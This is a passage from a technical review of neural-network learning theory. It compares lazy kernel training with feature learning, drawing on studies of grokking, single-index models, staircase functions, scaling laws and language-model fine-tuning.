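The theorem does not establish that the drift lowers the test error. In the two-weight model, weight decay moves the weights a further 0.35, from (1.272, 0.786) to (1, 1), without changing any prediction, so the test error stays the same. Boursier and colleagues argue that smaller weights often generalise better, especially after a lazy start, and their experiments on synthetic regression tasks support this. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

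### Is grokking really a change of regime?

Kumar and colleagues also found that lowering α eliminated grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Two later studies cast doubt on this evidence.

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) studies one-layer transformers that learn to add two numbers modulo 113. It shows that α is a poor control for laziness with AdamW, the optimiser usually used for this task. The usual correction, dividing the learning rate by α², works for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but AdamW already adjusts for the size of the gradients. With α = 10, the correction therefore makes the steps about 100 times smaller and weakens weight decay by the same factor. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the trend reversed, and a larger α led to earlier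 generalisation. The features also changed continuously during training, with no sign of an initial lazy phase.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated the hidden features from the output layer. They judged the features by how few random dimensions were enough to keep the classes linearly separable; fewer dimensions meant better features. Across modular addition and two other tasks, roughly 20% to 80% of the features' improvement on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. Meanwhile, the output layer adapted faster and favoured the training examples.

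Chou and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST example. Earlier researchers had produced grokking there by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. In that setup, the features got worse before test accuracy rose. The delay in test accuracy disappeared under standard training.

These results rule out a sudden switch from frozen to changing features in the networks studied. They are compatible with a gradual change in which the features improve more slowly than the output layer. The case for a lazy start remains strongest in Kumar and colleagues' polynomial example, where they could track the test loss using a few quantities.

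### When features come first and overfitting later

In other problems, late movement makes the network worse. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses gradient flow on noisy single-index data. The network's output is an average over m neurons, each with an output weight a and a vector of input weights of length one. The number of examples is proportional to the total number of input weights.

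With a mean-field start, where a does not grow with m, the network learns and overfits at very different times:

| Time | Hidden neurons | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| order 1 | turn towards the target direction | falls | falls with the training error |
| between 1 and m | stay aligned | falls slowly | roughly constant |
| order m and later | lose their alignment | falls to zero | rises |

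In the last phase, the output weights grow to order √m, which gives the network enough capacity to fit the noise. Montanari and Urbani call the loss of alignment "feature unlearning". The best time to stop is at the end of the initial learning phase. If the ratio of examples to weights stays fixed, larger networks start to overfit later.

When the output weights start at order √m, where m is the number of neurons, the early phase of training is lazy. In a time of order 1/m, each neuron moves only about 1/√m, and the network learns roughly the best linear approximation to the target. By a time of order 1, the neurons have moved by an amount of order 1, but perpendicular to the target direction, which lowers the training error and leaves the test error unchanged. With 10,000 neurons, each neuron moves about 0.01 while the network learns the linear approximation, then about 100 times as far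 while only the training error falls.

Most of this analysis replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions with the same mean and covariance, and solves the resulting equations partly numerically. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the Gaussian approximation, that the generalisation gap stays small for times much shorter than m^(1/4), where m is the number of neurons, if the network has a mean-field start and a bounded activation. For 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is only 10, while the predicted overfitting time is of order 10,000.

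Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that Γ behaves similarly on such problems, staying low at first and rising as the network overfits. Γ would also rise during grokking, even as the test error fell. Path length has the same weakness, since it can only increase. Movement late in training shows that the training loss, a penalty or noise is still changing the weights, and so possibly the function. Whether the function improves depends on the direction of the movement. In a single-index model, a researcher can compare that direction with the known target. For a network in practical use, the target is usually unknown, so the researcher needs new data to tell whether the extra movement helped.

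## What can adaptive networks learn that lazy ones cannot?

For the target (β · x)^p in d dimensions, the guarantee of Arora and colleagues requires on the order of d^p examples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that lazy fully connected networks do need about that many. Adaptive networks can need far fewer when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, because they can find those directions during training.

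### A kernel that treats all directions alike

Random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, so in the infinite-width limit, the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth does not change when all the inputs are rotated together. The kernel therefore spreads its capacity evenly over every direction the target might depend on.

In 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 independent cubic patterns that no linear or quadratic function can reproduce even in part. A rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for all of them. After training on n examples, its prediction is a combination of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. Averaged over all the directions the target could have, these functions can capture at most n/171,600 of a cubic pattern, or about 6% with 10,000 examples.

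Ghorbani and colleagues made this precise for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If n lies well between d^p and d^(p+1), kernel regression with a small penalty on the RKHS norm learns the best polynomial approximation of degree p and nothing beyond it. No other method based on a rotation-invariant kernel does better. For d = 100, leaving out constants, this gives:

| Number of examples | What the kernel method learns |
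|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | the linear part of the target |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | the linear and quadratic parts |
| 1,000,000 to 100,000,000 | everything up to the cubic part |

The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single coordinate, but in high dimensions it has almost no linear or quadratic part. A lazy network therefore needs about a million examples to do better than always predicting zero. If the target is x₁³ instead, the network can learn the linear part, 3x₁, which accounts for 60% of the variance, from a few thousand examples, but it again needs about a million to learn the other 40%.

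Limited width has a similar effect, even with unlimited data. A linearised two-layer network with far fewer than d² neurons cannot do better than a constant prediction on targets without linear and quadratic parts. Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with 30 and 50 dimensions, where the target was the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. A network did much better when they set its hidden weights to point along the coordinate axes. They chose those weights knowing the target, so the experiment shows that good weights exist but not that training finds them. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves a related result for targets that are single neurons. For some of these targets, a linearised network needs a width or coefficients exponential in d.

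These results depend on the inputs varying equally in all directions. If the inputs lay close to a 10-dimensional subspace, Ghorbani and colleagues would expect the number of examples a kernel method needs to depend on 10 instead of 100. A cubic target would then need about 1,000 examples.

### One hidden direction

Theorists usually study feature learning with a single-index model, in which the target is

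y = g(θ · x)

for an unknown direction θ of length one. The inputs are standard Gaussian, so z = θ · x is a standard Gaussian number. In principle about d examples are enough to find θ, but how many a practical algorithm needs depends on g.

One can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The first few after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent k of g is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in this sum. It is 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z, but 1 for z³, because its sum, (z³ − 3z) + 3z, includes a linear term.

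Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, explained why the lowest degree, k, matters. They trained one neuron with activation g and unit-length weights w, using each example only once. The overlap w · θ starts at about 1/√d. Near the start, the average gradient pushes w towards θ with a strength proportional to the overlap to the power k − 1. In 100 dimensions, where the overlap starts at about 0.1, the relative strength is 1 for k = 1, 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.01 for k = 3, while the noise in each step stays the same size.

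With k = 3 and a learning rate of δ/d, the push alone takes about d^1.5/δ steps to produce a substantial overlap, or 1,000/δ steps in 100 dimensions. Over T steps, the noise changes the overlap by about δ√T/d, which must not exceed the initial overlap of 0.1. The largest δ that keeps the noise within this limit is 0.1, and training then takes 10,000 steps, or d². In general, one-pass SGD needs of order d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to further logarithmic factors.

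For k ≥ 2, SGD uses nearly all of these examples to find a rough direction. Ben Arous and colleagues ran it from random starts on 90 million examples in 3,000 dimensions, with the target z³ − 3z, and it used most of them for this search. From a starting overlap of 0.5, it converged within 1.5 million examples. Their version of SGD rescales the weights to length one after every step, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proved a similar lower bound without the rescaling, about d^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 2.

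### Watching a feature appear in one step

With a large batch and a large learning rate, a network can learn a direction in a single step. Take a two-layer network whose initial output is zero. The first step on squared loss moves a hidden neuron with weights w and output weight a by

η · a · (average over the examples of y σ′(w · x) x)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. If g has a linear part, this average points mainly along θ. The sampling noise is roughly √(d/n) times as long, or a tenth as long with 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples. For a neuron that starts at length one with an overlap of 0.1 and moves towards θ, the cosine of the angle between its weights and θ becomes:

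| Length of the step along θ | Cosine after the step |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (nearly lazy) | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

Neurons with output weights of the opposite sign turn towards −θ. After a large step, most hidden neurons respond almost only to θ · x. The kernel is then no longer rotation-invariant, and the output layer only has to fit the one-dimensional curve g. After a small step, the neurons point almost where they started, so the output layer still has to fit the target using neurons that point in random directions.

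Ba and colleagues analysed such steps in 2022, as did Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi in separate work. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ba and colleagues needed of order d examples for information exponent 1, while Damian and colleagues needed about d² for a wider class of targets. The calculation above suggests a reason for the difference. If g has a quadratic part but no linear one, the average gradient still points along θ, but its length is proportional to the overlap, 1/√d. The noise, √(d/n), is smaller than that only when n exceeds d².

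### Using the same examples twice

Until 2024, many theorists took the information exponent as a basic limit on gradient descent with squared loss. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues showed in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) that it limits training on fresh examples, but that two steps on the same batch can get around it.

Suppose a neuron starts with zero weights. One step on an example (x, y) changes its weights to ησ′(0)yx. On a second step with the same example, the neuron's weighted sum is ησ′(0)‖x‖²y. The slope σ′ at that point is a non-linear function of y, so the second gradient multiplies x by a transformed label. If σ′ contains a quadratic term, for example, the transformed label contains y³. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, so the linear correlation between the label and the input gives no information about θ. But the average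 of y³z is 324, and this correlation moves the weights towards θ.

Dandi and colleagues tested this target in 5,000 dimensions with 15,000 examples per batch. Two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap with θ, but the network learned nothing when every step used a fresh batch. Neither method found θ for the fourth Hermite polynomial within a fixed number of steps. That polynomial is even, so x and −x have the same label, and no function of the label correlates with z.

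Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that reusing examples also brings the test error close to zero, which an overlap alone does not guarantee. Their result holds for every polynomial g, including even ones, and uses about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm trains the layers one after the other and uses specially chosen activations, but an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons behaved similarly in their experiments.

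They also collected the requirements of earlier methods. The table lists these for d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here q is the degree of g and k is its information exponent. "Smoothed" SGD averages the loss over nearby weights to strengthen the initial push.

| Method | Examples needed | For z³ | For z³ − 3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy fully connected network | d^q | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
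| One-pass SGD | d^(k−1), at least d | 100 | 10,000 |
| Smoothed one-pass SGD | d^(k/2), at least d | 100 | 1,000 |
| SGD that reuses examples | d | 100 | 100 |

The target's highest degree determines how many examples a lazy network needs, while its lowest degree determines the number needed for one-pass SGD. Reusing examples does not reduce the number a lazy network needs, because further passes only bring it closer to the same kernel solution.

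Reuse has limits too. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) defined the generative exponent k* as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), k* is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. For functions that are not polynomials, it can be arbitrarily large. Damian and colleagues proved that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at least about d^(k*/2) examples when k* exceeds 2, though for one class the proof relies on an unproved conjecture. These classes include gradient descent and SGD, according to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025). With k* = 4 and d = 100, such algorithms need at least about 10,000 examples, while a brute-force search over directions would need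 only about 100.

For even targets, reusing all the data for many steps can sometimes improve on d log d examples, which transforming the labels cannot do. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies the target z² with a neuron that has the same activation. In this setting, full-batch gradient flow on a simplified loss turns the weights towards the top eigenvector of Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The largest of n labels is about 2 log n, and an example with such a label can dominate the sum unless n is larger than about d log d. Cutting off large values of z² removes this problem, so full-batch training then needs only about d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d.

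Most of these calculations assume Gaussian inputs and little or no label noise. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can make even targets with a low generative exponent much harder for efficient algorithms to learn.

Real targets probably depend on more than one direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn a large class of polynomials in several hidden directions from about d examples, up to factors smaller than any fixed power of d. The first stage of training repeatedly multiplies each neuron's weights by a matrix whose largest eigenvalues belong to the hidden directions. For these targets, moving the weights further helps only up to a point. Stopping this stage too early leaves noise from the limited sample, but continuing too long turns all the neurons towards the strongest direction,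 and the network loses the others. The proof therefore stops training the first layer at an intermediate time.

### Staircases and parities

Learning one feature can make the next one visible. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and the target is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

At the start, y correlates with x₁ but with no other single coordinate. Take a neuron with bias 1 and the activation log(1 + e^h), a smooth version of the ReLU. Leaving out the network's own output, the average push on each weight is the average of yσ′(1 + w · x)xᵢ:

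| Weights so far | Push on w₁ | Push on w₂ | Push on w₃ | Push on any other weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ = w₂ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0 |

Once w₁ is nonzero, the slope of the neuron depends on x₁. Multiplying the label by that slope turns part of x₁x₂ into x₂, which gives w₂ a nonzero gradient. After w₂ has grown, the weight on x₃ gets a nonzero gradient in the same way. Abbe and colleagues use the term "staircase functions" for targets that can be learned step by step like this.

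A frozen kernel cannot use the steps, because learning x₁ does not change how it treats x₁x₂. It treats all 161,700 products of three coordinates alike, so by the counting argument it can capture at most about 6% of x₁x₂x₃ on average from 10,000 examples.

The parity x₁x₂x₃ on its own has no first step, because it correlates with no single coordinate. The push on w₁ depends on the product of the small random weights w₂ and w₃. If each is about 1/√d, the product is about 1/d, or 0.01 when d = 100, which is the same as the relative push for information exponent 3. Transforming the labels doesn't help either, because they take only two values, so any function of a label y can be written as a + by.

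This difficulty depends on each coordinate being equally likely to be +1 or -1. If each is +1 with probability 0.75, the parity has a covariance of 0.19 with each of its three coordinates, and a linear method can identify them.

### Does a frozen kernel carry anything to a new task?

Yang and Hu's theory implies that a network learns no features from pretraining in a fixed-kernel limit. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this counts against the fixed kernel as a model of real networks, because pretraining often helps real networks learn a second task from less data. With a fixed kernel, a network could use a car detector for the second task only if the detector already existed at random initialisation.

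A lazy network carries over the function it learned on the first task, f_A, but its kernel stays the same. Training on the second task adds to f_A a kernel regression on the remaining errors, y_B − f_A. If the second task has the same targets, there is nothing left to learn. If its targets have the opposite sign, the errors are twice as large as they would be from a zero output, and the weights have to move twice as far, even though a detector learned for the first task would be just as useful for the second.

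In Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiment, for example, the word vectors stayed essentially random in the NTK limit. According to the post, their feature-learning limit outperformed both the NTK and finite-width networks, but they could compute it only for networks with very few layers or linear activations, and its scaling differs from ordinary practice.

In the comments, the researcher johnswentworth objected that a feature need not be a single neuron, and that a combination of many neurons could change substantially even if each one barely moved. If 10,000 neurons each change by 0.01, a combination with weights of ±0.01 whose signs all match the changes shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With random signs, it shifts by only about 0.01. The post's author conceded that such combinations exist, but argued that the ones that change probably just follow the change in the output.

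Johnswentworth also pointed out that the starting function can speed up training and affect which solution it reaches. The author then weakened the claim from no transfer to the least transfer possible. The formula supports this weaker claim. Another study in the discussion had successfully used an NTK for transfer, but with a kernel computed after ordinary training had already changed the features.

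Commenters on a second post, *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, debated whether a theory of generalisation has to mention features. One suggested that networks might have a better prior over functions than the NTK does, and that a learner can update such a prior without learning features. The brute-force search for θ supports part of this view, because it learns a single-index model from about d examples without a hidden layer. So the limits above apply to fixed kernels, not to every learner with a fixed prior. But for networks trained by gradient descent, changing the hidden weights is the known way to find θ efficiently.

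### When lazy training does better

A network that concentrates on a few directions gains nothing if the target depends on all of them. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, showed that it can even generalise worse than a lazy one. They studied two-layer ReLU networks learning random functions on a sphere, with the functions' statistics the same in every direction. To represent the adaptive regime, they used the network that fits the training data perfectly with the smallest sum of absolute output weights, which corresponds to very weak weight decay. In their experiments, training from small initial weights gave similarly sparse solutions.

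This fit uses at most n distinct neuron directions for n examples. Woodworth and colleagues had found a similar preference for few non-zero coefficients after a small initialisation. This preference helps when the target is sparse, but a ReLU function built from few directions has sharp creases that a smooth target lacks. The lazy solution is smoother because each K(x, xᵢ) averages over infinitely many neurons.

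For very smooth targets in d dimensions, Petrini and colleagues predicted that the test error falls like n^(−2d/(d−1)) for the NTK and n^(−(d+2)/(d−1)) for the adaptive network:

| Dimension | Error after ten times the data, lazy | Error after ten times the data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.0001 | × 0.0001 |
| 3 | × 0.001 | × 0.003 |
| 5 | × 0.003 | × 0.018 |
| 10 | × 0.006 | × 0.046 |

The derivation is partly heuristic, but simulations in two, three and five dimensions supported it. For rough targets, the two regimes have the same exponent because the target's roughness limits both. The exponents also depend on the ReLU activation. With smooth activations, Petrini and colleagues still expect feature learning to do worse than lazy training on smooth targets, but they expect the error to scale with the same power of n in both regimes.

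They proposed the same explanation for fully connected networks on images, where lazy training had lower test error on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows, so a good classifier's output should hardly change. To test the explanation, they distorted images so that each pixel moved by about one position, and compared the resulting change in output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. The lazy networks were consistently less sensitive to the distortions. This fits the explanation but does not prove that greater sensitivity caused the feature-learning networks' higher error. Feature learning also helped by making the networks less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the edges of the images, but the harm outweighed this benefit. In convolutional networks, by contrast, feature learning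 usually improves image classification, and training makes the best of them more stable under such distortions.

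## Do networks used in practice train lazily?

Image classifiers trained from scratch with ordinary settings usually do not train lazily. Their kernels change substantially, and in convolutional networks this change usually improves test accuracy. Fine-tuning, or training an already trained network on a further task, can come much closer to the lazy regime, though how close depends partly on how one measures laziness.

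### Measures of laziness

The easiest measure to compute is the relative weight change, ‖θ_t − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖. It can be misleading, because in Kunin and colleagues' ReLU networks with upstream initialisation, the features changed quickly while the weights barely moved.

The kernel distance S ignores changes in the kernel's overall size. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, used the relative change ‖K_t − K₀‖/‖K₀‖, which also reflects changes in size.

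Researchers also check whether the kernel comes to match the labels. For a vector y of ±1 labels, the matrix yyᵀ has an entry of +1 for each pair of examples in the same class and −1 for each pair in different classes. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between this matrix and the kernel matrix, after centring both. It rises if training makes the network treat members of a class as more similar. Researchers can also calculate alignment using inner products of hidden activations in place of the kernel.

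A more direct test is to train the linearised network on the same data and compare its results with the original network's. But a linearised network can do badly simply because it learns too slowly. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, linearised a convolutional network that averages its last layer over all image positions. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%, while the exact infinite-width kernel reached 77%. The averaging makes the kernel's eigenvalues far more unequal, so some patterns take about a thousand times longer to learn.

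Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, found cases where the usual measures rank networks poorly. They trained two-layer networks to classify clouds of random points and varied the output multiplier, which sets how lazy training is. Weight change and both kinds of alignment separated the networks less clearly than a geometric measure called manifold capacity did. In another test, they kept the multiplier fixed and gave some networks worse initial features. The alignment between hidden activations and labels ranked the initial features in the wrong order.

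Manifold capacity, like the measure in Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues' grokking study, depends on how few random dimensions keep the classes' hidden activations linearly separable. When the classes are split at random into two groups, capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the groups. For ten classes, the capacity is 0.5 if they need 20 dimensions and 2 if they need only 5. Chou, Le and colleagues proved that, for a two-layer network after one gradient step, capacity increases with the learning rate and test accuracy increases with capacity.

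Capacity also measures how good the features were before training. Recurrent networks, which process their inputs one step at a time, change more during training if their initial weight matrix has low rank, so they count as richer by the older measures. Chou, Le and colleagues found that networks with low and high initial rank had about the same capacity after training. The low-rank networks changed more because they started with worse features.

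A larger change does not always mean more useful features. The same researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different output multipliers, then fitted a linear classifier on their last-layer features to predict the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving.

### Early comparisons of the two regimes

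In 2019 it was unclear which regime gave better test accuracy on real images. Chizat and colleagues had found that lazy training hurt convolutional networks, but their lazy networks had not fitted the training data. Geiger and colleagues compared networks that all fitted their training data. They used 10,000 training images per dataset and randomly split the classes into two groups, which the network had to tell apart. They varied the output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude and usually trained 10 to 20 networks for each setting.

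| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, handwritten letters, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST reduced to its ten main components | adaptive, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | adaptive |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear |

The boundary between the regimes lay where the change in the kernel was about as large as the initial kernel. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks lowered the test error in both regimes and made it almost independent of width. This suggests that wider networks did better mainly because their outputs depended less on the random initial weights. Even after averaging, the fully connected networks did better on Fashion-MNIST with lazy training.

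Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues compared finite networks with their exact infinite-width kernels, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for training. Computing one of these kernels typically took about 1,200 GPU hours. The finite networks had 2,048 neurons or 512 channels per layer and were trained with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives test accuracy under the NTK scaling.

| Network | One finite network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width NTK |
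|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% |
| Convolutional, last layer flattened | 61% | 71% | 67% |
| Convolutional, last layer averaged over positions | 81% | 85% | 77% |

The fully connected kernel beat a single network by 12 percentage points, but averaging several networks removed the gap, so the single network's lower accuracy came mostly from the randomness of its initial weights. That network was probably already close to lazy, since linearising it changed its accuracy by only two or three points. After averaging, only the convolutional networks did clearly better than the kernel.

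Common training practices changed the results considerably. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the flattened convolutional network from 61% to 76%, well above that of its kernel. For the position-averaging network, a preprocessing step that reduces correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83% and the network's from 81% to 84%. A comparison at one setting can therefore make the kernel look much better or much worse than it is.

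Later work confirmed that architecture matters and partly explained why. Petrini and colleagues attributed the worse performance of adaptive fully connected networks to their greater sensitivity to small distortions of the image. Geiger and colleagues report a follow-up with convolutional networks on MNIST, in which the test error fell as n^(−1/3) in the lazy regime and n^(−1/2) in the adaptive one, where n is the number of training images. At these rates, ten times as much data reduces the error to 46% of its previous value in the lazy regime and to 32% in the adaptive regime. A comparison at 10,000 images can therefore understate the benefit of learning features on larger datasets.

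### How quickly the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured how fast the kernel changed as the kernel distance S covered in 0.4 passes over the data, divided by that time. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes and then at a slow, steady speed, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

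One experiment tested when the kernel becomes useful. The network was trained normally for a while and linearised at its current weights, and then the linear model was trained further. Linearising after three or four passes through the training data gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at the start. When the network was linearised after 30 to 90 passes, the linear model did about as well as a network trained normally for all 200.

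In the first few passes the network also settled into one region of low loss. Two copies that continued with different random batches from a very early point ended in regions separated by a barrier of higher loss, but if they split after two or three passes, a straight line of low loss connected their final weights. This early phase was not lazy even with a very small learning rate, since non-linear training still beat the linearised model when both started in this phase.

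Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, disputed that there is a distinct fast phase. They extracted a convolutional network's kernel at different times during training, fitted it to the whole training set and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes. The error hardly changed for the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, and then fell along a nearly straight line until the network had fitted over 95% of its training data.

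The two sets of measurements are compatible. If the error after t passes is proportional to 1/√t, it halves between passes 1 and 4, again between passes 4 and 16, and again between passes 16 and 64. Plotted on a linear time axis, the error seems to drop suddenly and then level off, but each doubling of t reduces it by the same proportion. So a kernel taken early in training is much better than the initial one, but it misses much of what the network learns later.

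### Does more data close the gap?

If a kernel needed only a fixed factor more data than a network, it might still be a good model of how networks generalise. Vyas and colleagues tested this by measuring how fast the test error falls as the training set size n grows. Their main task was telling dogs from horses in synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, chosen because it provided hundreds of thousands of examples. They used the same optimiser settings for the network and its kernels, and fitted a power of n to the test error.

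| Model | Exponent | Error after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | × 0.65 | × 42 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | × 0.61 | × 26 |
| Network | 0.307 | × 0.49 | × 10 |

The kernels therefore fall further behind as the dataset grows. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate moderately, used full-batch training, or removed momentum or early stopping. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024.

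With a fixed training set of 4,000 images, the network's test error first fell as it widened, but at much greater widths it rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The effect was stronger on a second task, classifying house numbers as odd or even, where the researchers were able to use 4,096 channels. They had deliberately used the NTK scaling, which makes wider networks lazier, so the result does not apply to scalings such as μP that keep features changing.

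The kernel of a fully trained network generalised about as well as the network itself, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. But a kernel learned from a limited dataset improved more slowly than the network when given more data. Kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had learning-curve exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The network's better learning curve therefore comes from features that continue to improve as the dataset grows.

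Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a condition under which learning features improves such exponents. They studied how the loss falls with training time t when every batch is new. In the notation of Seroussi and colleagues' power laws, where the kernel's eigenvalues fall like k^(−p) and the squared initial errors like k^(−q), the difficulty of a task depends on

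β = (q − 1)/p

A smaller β means a harder task. If β is below 1, the distance that lazy training requires diverges, so the linear approximation eventually fails unless the network is infinitely lazy.

A lazy network's loss falls like t^(−β). In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the network can strengthen or weaken its initial features but cannot create new ones. Suppose its loss falls like t^(−χ). Their equations show that for hard tasks the kernel then grows like t^(1−χ), which speeds up learning. By time t, the network has learned as much as a fixed kernel would in a time of order t^(2−χ), so its loss is of order t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss must agree, which requires

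χ = β(2 − χ), or χ = 2β/(1 + β)

If β is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β, but feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

| β | Exponent, lazy | Exponent, adaptive | Loss after 100 times the training, lazy | Loss after 100 times the training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | × 0.32 | × 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | × 0.10 | × 0.046 |
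| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | × 0.032 | × 0.019 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | × 0.001 | × 0.001 |

The gain is smaller when a fixed amount of computation must be split between longer training and a larger model, because feature learning does not change how the final loss depends on model size. For p = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the best exponent in total computation rises only from 0.30 to 0.35.

The predicted exponents matched experiments with four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle, including tasks with β above 1. They also matched training on synthetic MNIST digits. On synthetic CIFAR-10 images, the loss followed the prediction at first and later fell faster, perhaps because the network learned features that are not combinations of its initial ones. Bordelon and colleagues consider β below 1 more typical of real datasets, which would explain why Vyas and colleagues found better learning curves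 for networks than for kernels. But the two studies' exponents are not directly comparable, because Bordelon and colleagues' are for training time on fresh data and Vyas and colleagues' are for the size of a fixed dataset.

### Fine-tuning language models

A pretrained network may need only a small change to learn a new task. By Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training is lazier when the initial output is closer to the target, and pretraining can bring it closer. The kernel at the pretrained weights also already contains learned features.

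Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model that is very small by current standards, on 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into filling in a blank, which resembles the model's pretraining. To classify a film review, for example, the model compares "great" and "terrible" as ways of completing "It was ...".

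They then fitted a kernel method using the gradients at the pretrained weights. With 64 examples per class, the average accuracies for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Fine-tuning with SGD | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
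| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning may not be lazy even when the kernel is accurate. On a news classification task, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not follow the linear approximation, apparently because the best learning rate was too large. Malladi and colleagues therefore counted a task as showing kernel behaviour only if it passed three tests. The kernel had to reach 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning, the linearised model had to achieve at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to be less than 2.0. The kernel could solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 consistently showed kernel behaviour.

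Malladi and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand, and two of them are lenient. One allows a linearised model to miss almost half of the improvement. The other allows the kernel's entries to change by more than their original size, whereas Geiger and colleagues placed the boundary of the lazy regime at a relative change of about 1 in the kernel as a whole. The results show that a kernel can often replace fine-tuning on small datasets, but they are weaker evidence that the features stay fixed.

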